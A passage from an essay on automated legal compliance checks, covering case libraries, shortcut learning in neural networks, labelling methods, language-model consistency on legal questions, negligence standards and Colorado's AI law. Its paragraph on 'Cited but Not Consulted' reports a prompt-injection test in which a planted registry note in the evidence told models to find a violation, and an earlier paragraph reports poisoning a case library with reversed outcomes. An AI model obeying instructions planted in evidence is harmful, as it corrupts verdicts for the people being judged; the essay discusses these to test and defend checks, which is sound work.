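An overruled case can do harm if it stays in the library. When Yao and colleagues reversed every stored outcome, DeepSeek's decisions shifted 25 points towards the false records. In a separate test, a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the influence of recorded outcomes only from 39 points to 22. Staff should therefore remove overruled cases from the search rather than attach warnings to them. They should keep a dated copy of each case, because the old interpretation may still govern earlier conduct, and review any later decisions that relied on the case. Caputo compares such corrections to Congress passing a law to overturn a court's decision. But such a law can reject a whole line of reasoning, whereas changing one label corrects only one case.

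The check also needs a way to recognise cases that the library does not cover. The system at Xiaohongshu refers a post to a human reviewer if no stored case is similar enough. This is sensible for unfamiliar content, but it would not help with the hot-water requests, because their texts are so similar. For a legal duty, the check should also look directly for facts that can decide the case, such as who caused the problem, and escalate the case when the evidence doesn't establish them.

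Generated cases cannot replace decided ones, because no authority has ruled on them. The Washington team used a model to write variations but left the judgements to people. AutoLaw's generator writes each scenario as a violation, so the outcome is fixed in advance. This works best for a clear rule, such as the ban on eating on Singapore's trains, but hard cases arise even there. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Sarah, who bites into a sandwich on a train because a medical condition requires her to eat immediately. The generated precedent is about a commuter who sneaks a bite, and the jury finds a violation by two votes to one. The only difficulty in the case is whether medical need is an excuse, and the precedent contains no ruling on that.

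A model would need an interpretation of the duty of reasonable care before it could write an example of carelessness, and the library would then present that interpretation as precedent. Generated cases are more useful as questions for lawyers. An airline could have a model write 50 variations on *Moffatt*, for instance changing how prominently the chatbot linked to the correct fare page, and ask its lawyers to decide them. The answers would be only the lawyers' opinions, but the airline would find out where its lawyers disagreed before a customer sued.

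## Neural networks that predicted a legal outcome without learning the rule

A developer can train a neural network on decided cases instead of storing them in a library that people can read and correct. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the recorded outcomes. Nobody then has to identify the relevant facts by hand, as CATO's builders did. But the network may match the outcomes without following the legal rule, and a high accuracy score can hide this. Bench-Capon (1993) demonstrated the problem in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, using a welfare benefit he invented for the purpose.

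### An invented welfare benefit

The benefit helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

- The applicant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
- The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
- The applicant is the patient's spouse.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
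- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The last condition makes little sense as policy, but it tests whether a network can learn that distance counts against some applicants and in favour of others. Bench-Capon used an invented rule because he needed to know the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

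A program generated 2,400 training cases. Each contained 12 facts relevant to the conditions and 52 irrelevant numbers. Half the applicants qualified. The program divided the rest equally among the six conditions, made them fail their assigned condition, and filled in the other facts at random. Most refused applicants therefore failed several conditions.

Bench-Capon trained three small networks, which classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases correctly. The irrelevant numbers barely reduced their accuracy. He then tested how the networks applied the age condition, using applicants who met every other condition and varying only their age and sex. Two of the networks approved nearly everyone, including young children. The third set the pensionable age far too low, with a gap of 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition.

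The high scores were possible because an applicant who failed one condition had usually failed another. Suppose a network applies only the marriage condition. It catches the 200 refused applicants whom the program had made fail that condition. It also catches about half of the other 1,000, who happen to fail it by chance. Each further condition catches more of those who remain:

| Conditions the network applies | Refused applicants caught, of 1,200 | Correct answers, of 2,400 |
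|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1,900 (79%) |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,200 (92%) |
| 3 | 1,125 | 2,325 (97%) |
| 4 | 1,175 | 2,375 (99%) |

A network could therefore ignore two of the six conditions and still get almost 99% of ordinary cases right. The networks' overall accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% when Bench-Capon tested them on refused applicants who had failed only one condition.

### The replication and the effect of better training data

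Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. They also trained networks on 50,000 cases, in case the original networks had simply seen too few, and on cases in which every refused applicant failed exactly one condition. These are the average results for their simplest network over 50 runs:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age condition alone | Distance condition alone |
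|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

Half of the applicants in the distance test qualified, so a network could score 50% by approving everyone. In the age test 57.5% did not qualify, so refusing everyone would have scored higher than the network's 52%. A network that ignored two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83% on the single-failure cases. This network scored 72%, so it must have applied some of those four badly too.

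The choice of training cases mattered more than their number. A network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases learned the age and distance conditions better than one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Networks trained on 50,000 single-failure cases learned the correct age thresholds but still made some mistakes. Retraining had worked less well in 1993, when Bench-Capon's networks learned the five-year difference between men and women but approved women from about 45 and men from about 50. One of the three retrained networks never performed much above 80%.

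Somebody also has to know the six conditions to generate cases that fail only one. Bench-Capon suggested that most refused claimants in real data would fail only one or two conditions, because people rarely claim a benefit they have no chance of getting. He did not think this argument was conclusive. For corporate duties, it seems at least as likely that most decisions against companies concern those that did almost everything wrong, because a regulator with limited staff may choose to pursue them. A check trained on those decisions could then miss a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly but ignored every complaint.

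Bench-Capon acknowledged that the benefit he used was not truly open-textured, since its conditions were exact and merely withheld from the network. He got broadly the same results when he blurred the boundaries. But with a real vague duty, nobody has a complete list of conditions to compare with what the network has learned.

### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues then tried a real legal rule, the duty under the Dutch civil code to repair damage caused by a wrongful act. Their version has five conditions built from ten yes/no facts. There must be damage, the act must have caused it, and the act must be unlawful. If the act is unlawful only because it broke a statute, the statute must have been meant to prevent that kind of damage. The act must also be imputable to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion. For example, Dutch law does not impute a wrongful act to a child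 under 14.

Ten yes/no facts allow 1,024 possible cases, and the duty arises in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to include practically every possible case, were almost perfect. Steging and colleagues also trained networks on 500 examples, which covered about a third of the possible cases. These networks scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test, but when an act met every condition except imputability, the largest network wrongly predicted a duty 87.5% of the time.

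Arithmetic again explains this. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. Half of the training examples were cases without a duty, so a training set of 500 would contain about four examples from which the network could learn that imputability matters. The mistake would also barely lower the score on an ordinary test, because a network that ignored imputability but got everything else right would still score about 99%.

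Steging and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles unit testing, in which programmers test each small part of a program separately. An expert chooses one legal condition and writes cases that meet all the others, so that the outcome depends on that condition alone. On the imputability test, the networks trained on 500 cases scored between 91% and 94%, but a network could score 87.5% by always finding a duty, because 87.5% of the acts in that test were imputable. The developer should therefore look separately at the cases where the condition fails.

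### Judgments that give away their outcome

Models trained on real judgments can take a different shortcut, because judges write up the facts after deciding the case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,158 claims decided by the UK Employment Tribunal. Given a short description and a summary of the facts, the models had to predict whether each claim succeeded. The summaries were written under instructions to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found clues to it in about a quarter of the test claims.

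Watson and colleagues then trained a simple model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". These were 4% of the phrases available to the full model. The restricted model predicted outcomes better than doctoral students in employment law who worked from the same summaries. When the researchers retrained the full model without the 200 phrases, its score barely fell.

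That second result is encouraging but may be too optimistic. A language model chose the 200 phrases, and when two legal reviewers classified a sample of 30, they agreed with it only 67% and 53% of the time, so other revealing phrases may have remained.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A developer who has no decided cases can pay people to label examples. The labelers can judge whether someone broke the rule, or they can judge only the facts and let a program apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these two methods produce different verdicts.

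The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and an item with any one of them violated the code. For each code, the researchers paid online workers to label 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people said which features each item had, without seeing the code, and a program worked out whether the item violated it. Another 20 read the code, said whether each item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

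The two methods should have given the same results, but the factual answers produced more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, 38% of the images received significantly different verdicts. People who judged violations also reported fewer of the prohibited features, so they were not simply excusing features they had noticed.

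A significant difference remained even when Balagopalan and colleagues told a further group what the clothes, meals, dogs or comments had to be suitable for. Not knowing this could have explained the difference, since clothing can be revealing for an office but not for a party. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm somebody. For example, a tenant might lose their pet if someone wrongly finds that it violates a rule, but nobody is harmed if someone only describes the dog wrongly.

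Models trained on factual labels were also worse at predicting people's judgements about violations than models trained on the other set, and they found too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels would have. The image and text models were small and are now old, but a more capable model trained on the same labels could reproduce the difference between the two sets more faithfully.

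Balagopalan and colleagues measure this loss by treating the direct judgements as correct, although they leave open which method of judging is right. A lawyer could object that the codes left no room for leniency, because a dog is prohibited if it is large. But somebody still has to decide whether a borderline dog counts as large, and the law often specifies who should get the benefit of the doubt, as when it requires stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for damages. A check that combines yes/no answers, like the verifier built by Pitis and colleagues, may be stricter than a person who judges the whole case, even if people would accept each answer as a description of the facts. Its builders should therefore compare its final verdicts with direct judgements about violations.

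### What has improved in language models

A developer can state the six conditions of Bench-Capon's benefit in a current language model's prompt. This is a major advance over the networks of 1993, which had to learn them from examples. Developers still need to know whether the model's verdict depends on the facts that matter in law and on no others.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested this with a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman is severely injured in an accident while her friend is driving, and the court must choose between Kansas law, which caps her damages, and Nebraska law, which does not. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's standard, it applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment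 treated as the state where both people lived. The experiment also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which should not affect the choice of law.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

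Sympathy had no significant effect on any of the models or on the judges. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal. There too it followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy influenced the 31 federal judges who had decided the same appeal.

GPT-4.1 scored 50%, getting every case right under South Dakota's standard and every case wrong under Wyoming's rule. Apparently it always chose the state where the two people lived, a mistake much like those of the early networks. A developer who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have seen a perfect score.

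The newest models in the experiment did not make this mistake. But Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one answer, because a court may also consider where the accident happened and other connections. Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may have been legitimate uses of discretion. A score of 100% on the standard therefore shows that a model was consistent, but the model may have been applying the standard as if it were a rule.

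Tests with more varied changes gave worse results. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They altered details that should be irrelevant, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, and found inconsistent and biased sentences across the models. Larger and more recent models were not significantly fairer. These results may look so different from Posner and Saran's partly because a sentence in months can reveal a bias too small to change a choice between two states' laws. The models also predate those of late 2026.

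A model that ignored every change would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details, so *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tests changes that should alter the result. The researchers might turn an intentional act into a negligent one and see whether the model chose different criminal statutes. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should and 0.69 for choosing the correct statutes. When the researchers added misleading material that should have made no difference, such as an inapplicable statute or an irrelevant expert opinion, its list of statutes stayed the same only 6% of the time. This is a strict measure, because one added or missing statute counts as a change.

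Chen and colleagues improved these results by translating the statutes into formal conditions and using a logic program to check whether the facts satisfied them. The score for appropriate changes rose to 0.84, and the list of statutes stayed the same 26% of the time when misleading material was present. But they leave open-textured rules to future work, so the method does not yet help with a duty of reasonable care.

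### Irrelevant changes that still matter

More recent models can still change their answers when only the form of the question changes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 510 judgements about legal documents and reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 68 of its answers when it considered 17 statements one at a time instead of together, although the number of correct answers fell by only five. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, changed 51 answers when the researchers reordered the statements, and it got one fewer right. Overall accuracy hid these changes because new mistakes and corrections nearly cancelled out.

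The language a rule is written in can also affect a model's verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), models judged Korean customer-support conversations, some of which only indirectly mentioned circumstances that fell under an exception. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading of the rule 78% of the time when the rule was in Korean and 65% when it was in English. Random variation probably explains little of this difference, because the model gave nearly identical verdicts when it received the same request three times.

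Instructions hidden in the evidence are a more serious danger, since the company under review often supplies that evidence. *Cited but Not Consulted* added a fake registry note to the facts of human rights cases that told the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five small open models followed the instruction in 73% to 96% of cases. Larger models may resist better, but a compliance check is still worth testing with a similar note that says the company has complied.

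Developers can test language models on one condition at a time, much as Steging and colleagues tested their networks. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) does this with invented systems of rules. A logic program calculates the correct answer before and after each change to the facts, so no person or language model has to determine it.

No program can calculate whether someone took reasonable care, but lawyers can often agree on the effect of a single change. For an airline's chatbot, they might write two case files that differ only in whether managers knew about earlier complaints. A finding of carelessness should be more likely if the managers knew, while changing the customer's name or the order of the documents should have no effect. The lawyers should include files in which the airline did everything else well, because a check that ignores complaints could still give the right verdict on an airline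 that was careless in every other way.

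## Reasonable care as judged by jurors and language models

One famous account of negligence does treat reasonable care as a calculation. Negligence law asks whether someone behaved as a reasonable person would have in the circumstances. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand turned that question into a formula. Someone is careless if they leave out a precaution for which

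B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Maria Calles argued this way when she sued the lighter company Scripto, according to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*. Childproofing the lighters would have cost $50 million, she said, compared with potential damages of $200–270 million.

### The Hand formula applied to a chatbot

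Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a year about doses of medicine. For $200,000 a year, the chain could have pharmacists read every answer before it goes out. Assume that they would catch every dangerous answer, that one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a serious injury, and that each injury costs $2 million. With so many answers, P × L becomes the expected loss over a year:

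| Rate of dangerous answers | Dangerous answers a year | Expected loss a year | Must the chain pay for the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | $200,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $100,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | No |

The chain tests the chatbot on 3,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. At 95% confidence, this rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, so the result is compatible with every row of the table. To show that the rate is below the break-even point, the chain would need about 15,000 test questions without a dangerous answer. The share of dangerous answers that injure someone is also a guess, and is harder to test because the chain seldom learns what patients did next. If that share were one in 20, the break-even rate would fall to 1 in 25,000 and the chain would need about 75,000 test questions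 without a dangerous answer.

A program can do this arithmetic, but whoever supplies the probability largely determines the verdict. A more honest check would report the break-even rate and escalate the case if the evidence did not show whether the chatbot's rate was above or below it.

Jurors often never see the cost-benefit formula for negligence. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, points out that standard American jury instructions usually tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without defining it, while appellate courts usually interpret negligence in terms of costs and benefits. Juries can also reject a cost-benefit defence. McDonald's argued that cooler coffee would burden its average customer, such as a long-distance lorry driver, more than it would benefit them. The jury still held the company responsible for serving coffee at 180°F (82°C), which is hot enough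 to cause third-degree burns within seconds.

### What laypeople count as careful

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested what ordinary people look for when they judge carelessness. Participants read about someone who had left out a precaution and rated how negligent that person was. Some learned that 90% of people took the precaution and others that only 10% did. Jaeger also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. In all four experiments, the ratings depended on what other people did and not on whether the precaution was cost-justified. In the last two, Jaeger also examined whether participants compared the person's behaviour with average behaviour or with something better, and found some support for both.

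Jaeger later found that cost-justification did have some influence, but that the probability of harm mattered far more than it should under the formula. People judged conduct more harshly as the risk rose, whether or not the precaution cost less than the expected loss. Jurors might therefore judge the pharmacy chain more harshly if 1 in 10,000 of its answers were dangerous instead of 1 in 100,000, although the chain would not be negligent under the formula in either case.

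Relying on common practice to judge reasonable care is risky when a technology is new. If hardly any pharmacies have staff review their chatbots' answers, laypeople may think a chain is careful because it does as much as its competitors. Hand rejected common practice as a defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned tugboats without working radios. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

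### Arbel's simulated jurors

If lay judgements matter, a company might want to know them before a dispute begins. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models could supply them. He repeated three published experiments with eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated judgements.

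Each prompt described a person for the model to imitate. One was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who leans Democrat and has an IQ of 102. In the experiments that compared versions of a story, Arbel assigned the versions at random and ran each judgement in a new session. The model therefore never saw two versions in the same session, which could have let it guess that they were supposed to produce different answers.

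The first experiment was Jaeger's. The second, originally by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, was about a customer who buys a product mainly to earn reward points. The shop assistant lies about what the product is in one version and about whether it earns points in the other. Participants rated how far the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered.

| Measure | People | Models imitating people |
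|---|---|---|
| Change in negligence rating if the precaution is common instead of rare (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Change in negligence rating if the precaution is expensive instead of cheap | −1.11 (not significant) | −4.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the product (1–7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about points (1–7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the product mattered (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
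| How much the lie about points mattered (1–7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |

The models' ratings moved in the same directions as people's. They reproduced an odd result from Sommers's experiment, in which people thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer but saw more consent after it. Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after that lie, and seven rated the lie as more important to the customer.

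The models were much less accurate about the sizes of the effects. Common practice affected their judgments about twice as strongly as it affected people's. Cost also affected the models' judgments noticeably, but had no significant effect on people's. When the prompts left out the descriptions of people, the cost effect grew to −6.75, although the effect of common practice, at +8.50, was slightly closer to the human one.

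An automated check must produce a verdict, and the gap between people's ratings and the models' could reverse it. If a developer counted any consent rating above 4, the middle of the scale, as a "yes", people's average rating would mean that the customer who was lied to about points had consented, while the models' average would mean that the customer had not. Arbel accepts that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than at measuring how much it matters. This makes them more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot's warning than for deciding whether either version is good enough.

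In the third experiment, a consumer hears that a service has no fee but later finds a $2.99 charge that the fine print allows. All eight models gave the same ranking as laypeople: a court would probably enforce the charge, the consumer had consented to it only to some extent, and it was not very fair. Five models gave ratings closer to those of laypeople than to those of people trained at Harvard and Yale law schools, which is too few to rule out chance. Mistral Medium was among the best matches for laypeople on negligence but resembled the lawyers here, so a developer who validates a model on one legal question cannot assume that it will imitate the public on another.

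The models may also have read about these experiments during training, since all three had already been published. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing the versions, but it could still have learned the results from a published article, and Arbel acknowledges that he cannot rule this out entirely. The cost effect is some evidence against simple copying, because a model that repeated Jaeger's 2021 findings would have ignored cost. A stronger test would use new stories and collect the human answers only after the models had answered.

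### Predicting jurors, deciding correctly and having authority

Even a model that matched laypeople's ratings perfectly would have limited uses. A company could use it to estimate how a jury might react, for example when deciding whether to settle a claim. But jurors hear evidence and argument from both sides and deliberate, whereas these experiments collected individual reactions to short stories. An average can also hide disagreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), another test of models on legal reasonableness, notes that scholars have argued for decades that such judgements may differ between demographic groups. Arbel warns that models favour majority views and may reproduce the majority's blind spots.

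A model can predict jurors accurately and still reach the wrong decision. On Hand's view, a juror who excuses a company because its competitors are equally careless makes a mistake, and an accurate simulation would reproduce it. Jaeger disagrees in part, arguing that other people's conduct should help to define reasonable care. Arbel distinguishes legal tests by how much they depend on public opinion. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer is largely a question about what consumers think, but negligence also involves what people ought to do. In *Moffatt*, simulated customers might have helped to show how people would understand the chatbot's answer and the link beneath it, but they could not have settled how much testing Air Canada should have done.

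Posner and Saran's experiments show, conversely, that a model can follow the law and still predict judges badly. GPT-5 always followed the expected law in their choice-of-law experiment, so its answers would have matched only about half of the federal judges' decisions. The judges followed the rule somewhat more often than the standard, though not significantly so, while GPT-5 followed both equally often.

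GPT-4o's disregard for sympathy was an advantage in the war crimes appeal, where sympathy had no legal relevance. In negligence, however, a fact that arouses sympathy can also bear on the duty. Jake Moffatt's bereavement made him a sympathetic claimant, but it is also a reason for an airline to take extra care with information about bereavement fares, because grieving customers may be too distressed to compare web pages. A check that filtered out such facts as merely emotional would omit part of what a careful company considers.

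Accuracy would not give a model the authority to decide what care was reasonable. A jury usually decides that, although according to Lawfare, legislatures and agencies can settle some matters in advance by making the breach of a specific rule proof of negligence. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) summarize their war crimes study and conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them.

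Scholars disagree about whether a model's opinion should count as evidence. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) argue in *Majoritarian Signals* that courts could, after careful scrutiny, use the majority patterns in models to help interpret open-ended standards. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that models can make judging more objective. The evidence may also be unstable. Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found that the answers were inconsistent over time, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges*.

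Arbel wants courts that consult a model to disclose the model, prompt and simulated people they used, so that the parties can challenge the result with alternatives. Companies should keep the same records for a compliance check, including runs with unfavorable results. Otherwise a company could try eight models and several prompts, and report only the combination that produced a finding of reasonable care.

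### Whose care is the yardstick

Courts could also judge AI developers against others in their profession, as they do doctors, instead of against an ordinary person. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, a jury decides what is reasonable under the ordinary standard, whereas the profession decides under a professional one. A professional standard would give the AI industry's customary practices the force of law. That could help engineers who press for safer design if good practices are already customary, but it could also protect developers who skip a test if the whole industry skips it.

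Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes comparing the AI system itself with everyone who does the same activity. The system would be negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI. Diamantis prefers this to strict liability, which makes a company pay even if nobody was at fault. He thinks such rigid solutions would dampen innovation and put domestic firms at a disadvantage, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*.

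Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles, system A causes 1 and system B causes 3:

| | Share of miles: humans | Share of miles: A | Share of miles: B | Combined rate | Is B negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | 90% | 5% | 5% | 3.8 | No |
| Later years | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 | Yes |

System B is unchanged and still safer than a human driver, but it fails in the later years because system A has lowered the average. Diamantis sees this as an advantage, since the standard rises as algorithms improve and spread. The standard also works when there are few algorithms to compare. If B were the only AI system on the road, the combined rate would lie between B's rate and the human rate, so B would pass exactly when it was at least as safe as human drivers.

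This test would suit an automatic check, and it covers every kind of injury, whereas the driver models cover only a few motorway situations. But it measures outcomes rather than care. The maker of system A could skip a cheap repair that would prevent half of its remaining injuries and still pass, even though skipping it would be negligent under the Hand formula. And once there are no human drivers left, the worse of two extremely safe systems would always count as negligent, however small the difference.

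The comparison also requires deciding what counts as the same activity. A system that drives only in good weather should not get credit for avoiding accidents on icy roads. For a chatbot that gives advice, there may be no human rate to compare it with, because few companies record how often their staff mislead customers and what happens afterwards.

The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn has proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard, under which a court would look more closely at the decision that caused the harm. The court would ask whether the algorithm chose reasonably, much as it would for a person, while allowing for the different strengths and weaknesses of people and machines. This would ease one problem with evidence, because a chatbot's trace at least contains the answer it gave.

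However, the court would still need to decide what a reasonable algorithm does. An algorithm never gets tired, which is a reason to expect more of it than of a person, but it may make bizarre mistakes that no person would. If the court finds every such mistake unreasonable, it may discourage the use of a system that is much safer overall. If it excuses a mistake because no developer could have prevented it, the court is judging the developer's care again and would need the emails and test records that the trace lacks.

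### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI act required the companies that develop or deploy "high-risk" systems, rather than the systems themselves, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, and CFO Dive reports that the company objected particularly to the reasonable care duty. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) explains that a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April 2026.

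Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It removes the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The attorney general said he would not enforce the old act in the meantime, so the duty is ending without an enforcement case to show what it required.

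The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies more on specific procedures. For example, if an automated system materially influences a decision to refuse someone a job or a loan, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. A program can check whether the deadline was met. Several of the law's requirements are still vague, although Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as removing "vague standards". The deployer must offer "meaningful human review" of the decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it is again unclear how much a deployer should spend on a precaution. The reviewer must not simply default to the system's output, but if a reviewer upholds 500 decisions in a row, the record alone will not show whether the system was right each time or the reviewer stopped checking.

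The attorney general may clarify when a system "materially influences" a decision by adopting presumptions and objective indicators, which would be official, unlike a company's own tests. But complying with the new law is no defence under any other law, and Goodwin expects businesses to keep using AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In discrimination cases, the new law also divides fault between developer and deployer according to their "relative fault". If a developer failed to mention a known weakness in its hiring software and an employer ignored complaints from rejected applicants, a court would still have to decide how much each contributed to the violation.

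## Five models reading the same written principles differently

Colorado's new law still contains phrases such as "meaningful human review", which two readers could apply differently to the same facts. AI developers have the same problem with the rules they write for their models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its responses using a principle drawn at random from a written list. A judge model then picks which of two responses better follows a principle, and the developer trains the final model on those choices. How the judge model applies a vague phrase therefore affects how the final model behaves.

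In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues measured how much models differ in interpreting the same written principles. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into requirements beginning "Your response must". Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then read real chatbot conversations and answered yes or no to whether the response complied. The models judged 1,000 conversations against all 56 principles, and 5,000 against the five that had caused the most disagreement.

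For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in 94% of conversations on a principle requiring that a response "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and in 24% on a principle about opposing torture and slavery.

The equality principle probably caused so much disagreement because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the response supplies one. A judge who read the principle literally would fail the response because it recognises no right at all, while a judge who considered the principle's purpose would see nothing wrong with it. The verifier built by Pitis and colleagues can answer "not applicable", but these judges could not. Asking them first whether the principle was relevant might have removed much of the disagreement.

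### The entropy of a set of verdicts

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. If p is the share of judges who answer yes and q the share who answer no, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Five judges can produce three different scores:

| Split | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
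| 5 to 0 | All judges agree | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) | 0.97 |

A principle's score is the average over all conversations. The equality principle scored 0.81, which means the judges split three to two in roughly half the conversations.

Entropy measures agreement but not correctness, so five judges who all give the wrong answer score a perfect 0. Unlike kappa, it also does not correct for chance agreement. If hardly any response could break a principle, the judges will nearly always say that responses comply, and the entropy will be low however vague the wording is.

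### Telling every judge how to read

One way to reduce disagreement is to leave the principle unchanged and tell the judges how to interpret it. To do this, He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on *Reading Law*, a book by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner about the canons that lawyers use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" strategy, a judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, while under the "broad" strategy it considers what the principle's designer wanted to achieve, even if that means departing from the text. Other strategies are more specific. Under "negative implication", for example, a judge assumes that anything missing from a list was left out on purpose.

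All five judges received the same strategy and judged the same conversations again. These are the average entropies for the five most disputed principles:

| The response must... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad) |
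| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (make the parts compatible) |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (give every word a meaning) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but much remained even under the best one, and the best strategy varied by principle. The broad strategy slightly increased disagreement about human control.

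Agreement among judges is also a poor reason for choosing a strategy. In Fuller's example of the law against sleeping in stations, judges who all read narrowly would convict the passenger who nodded off, and judges who all read broadly would release him. Both panels would agree completely, with an entropy of 0. A developer can't avoid the choice by giving no instruction, because models tend toward one reading even without it. Where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, the uninstructed models usually gave the broad verdict, but for a principle about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, most tended toward the narrow one.

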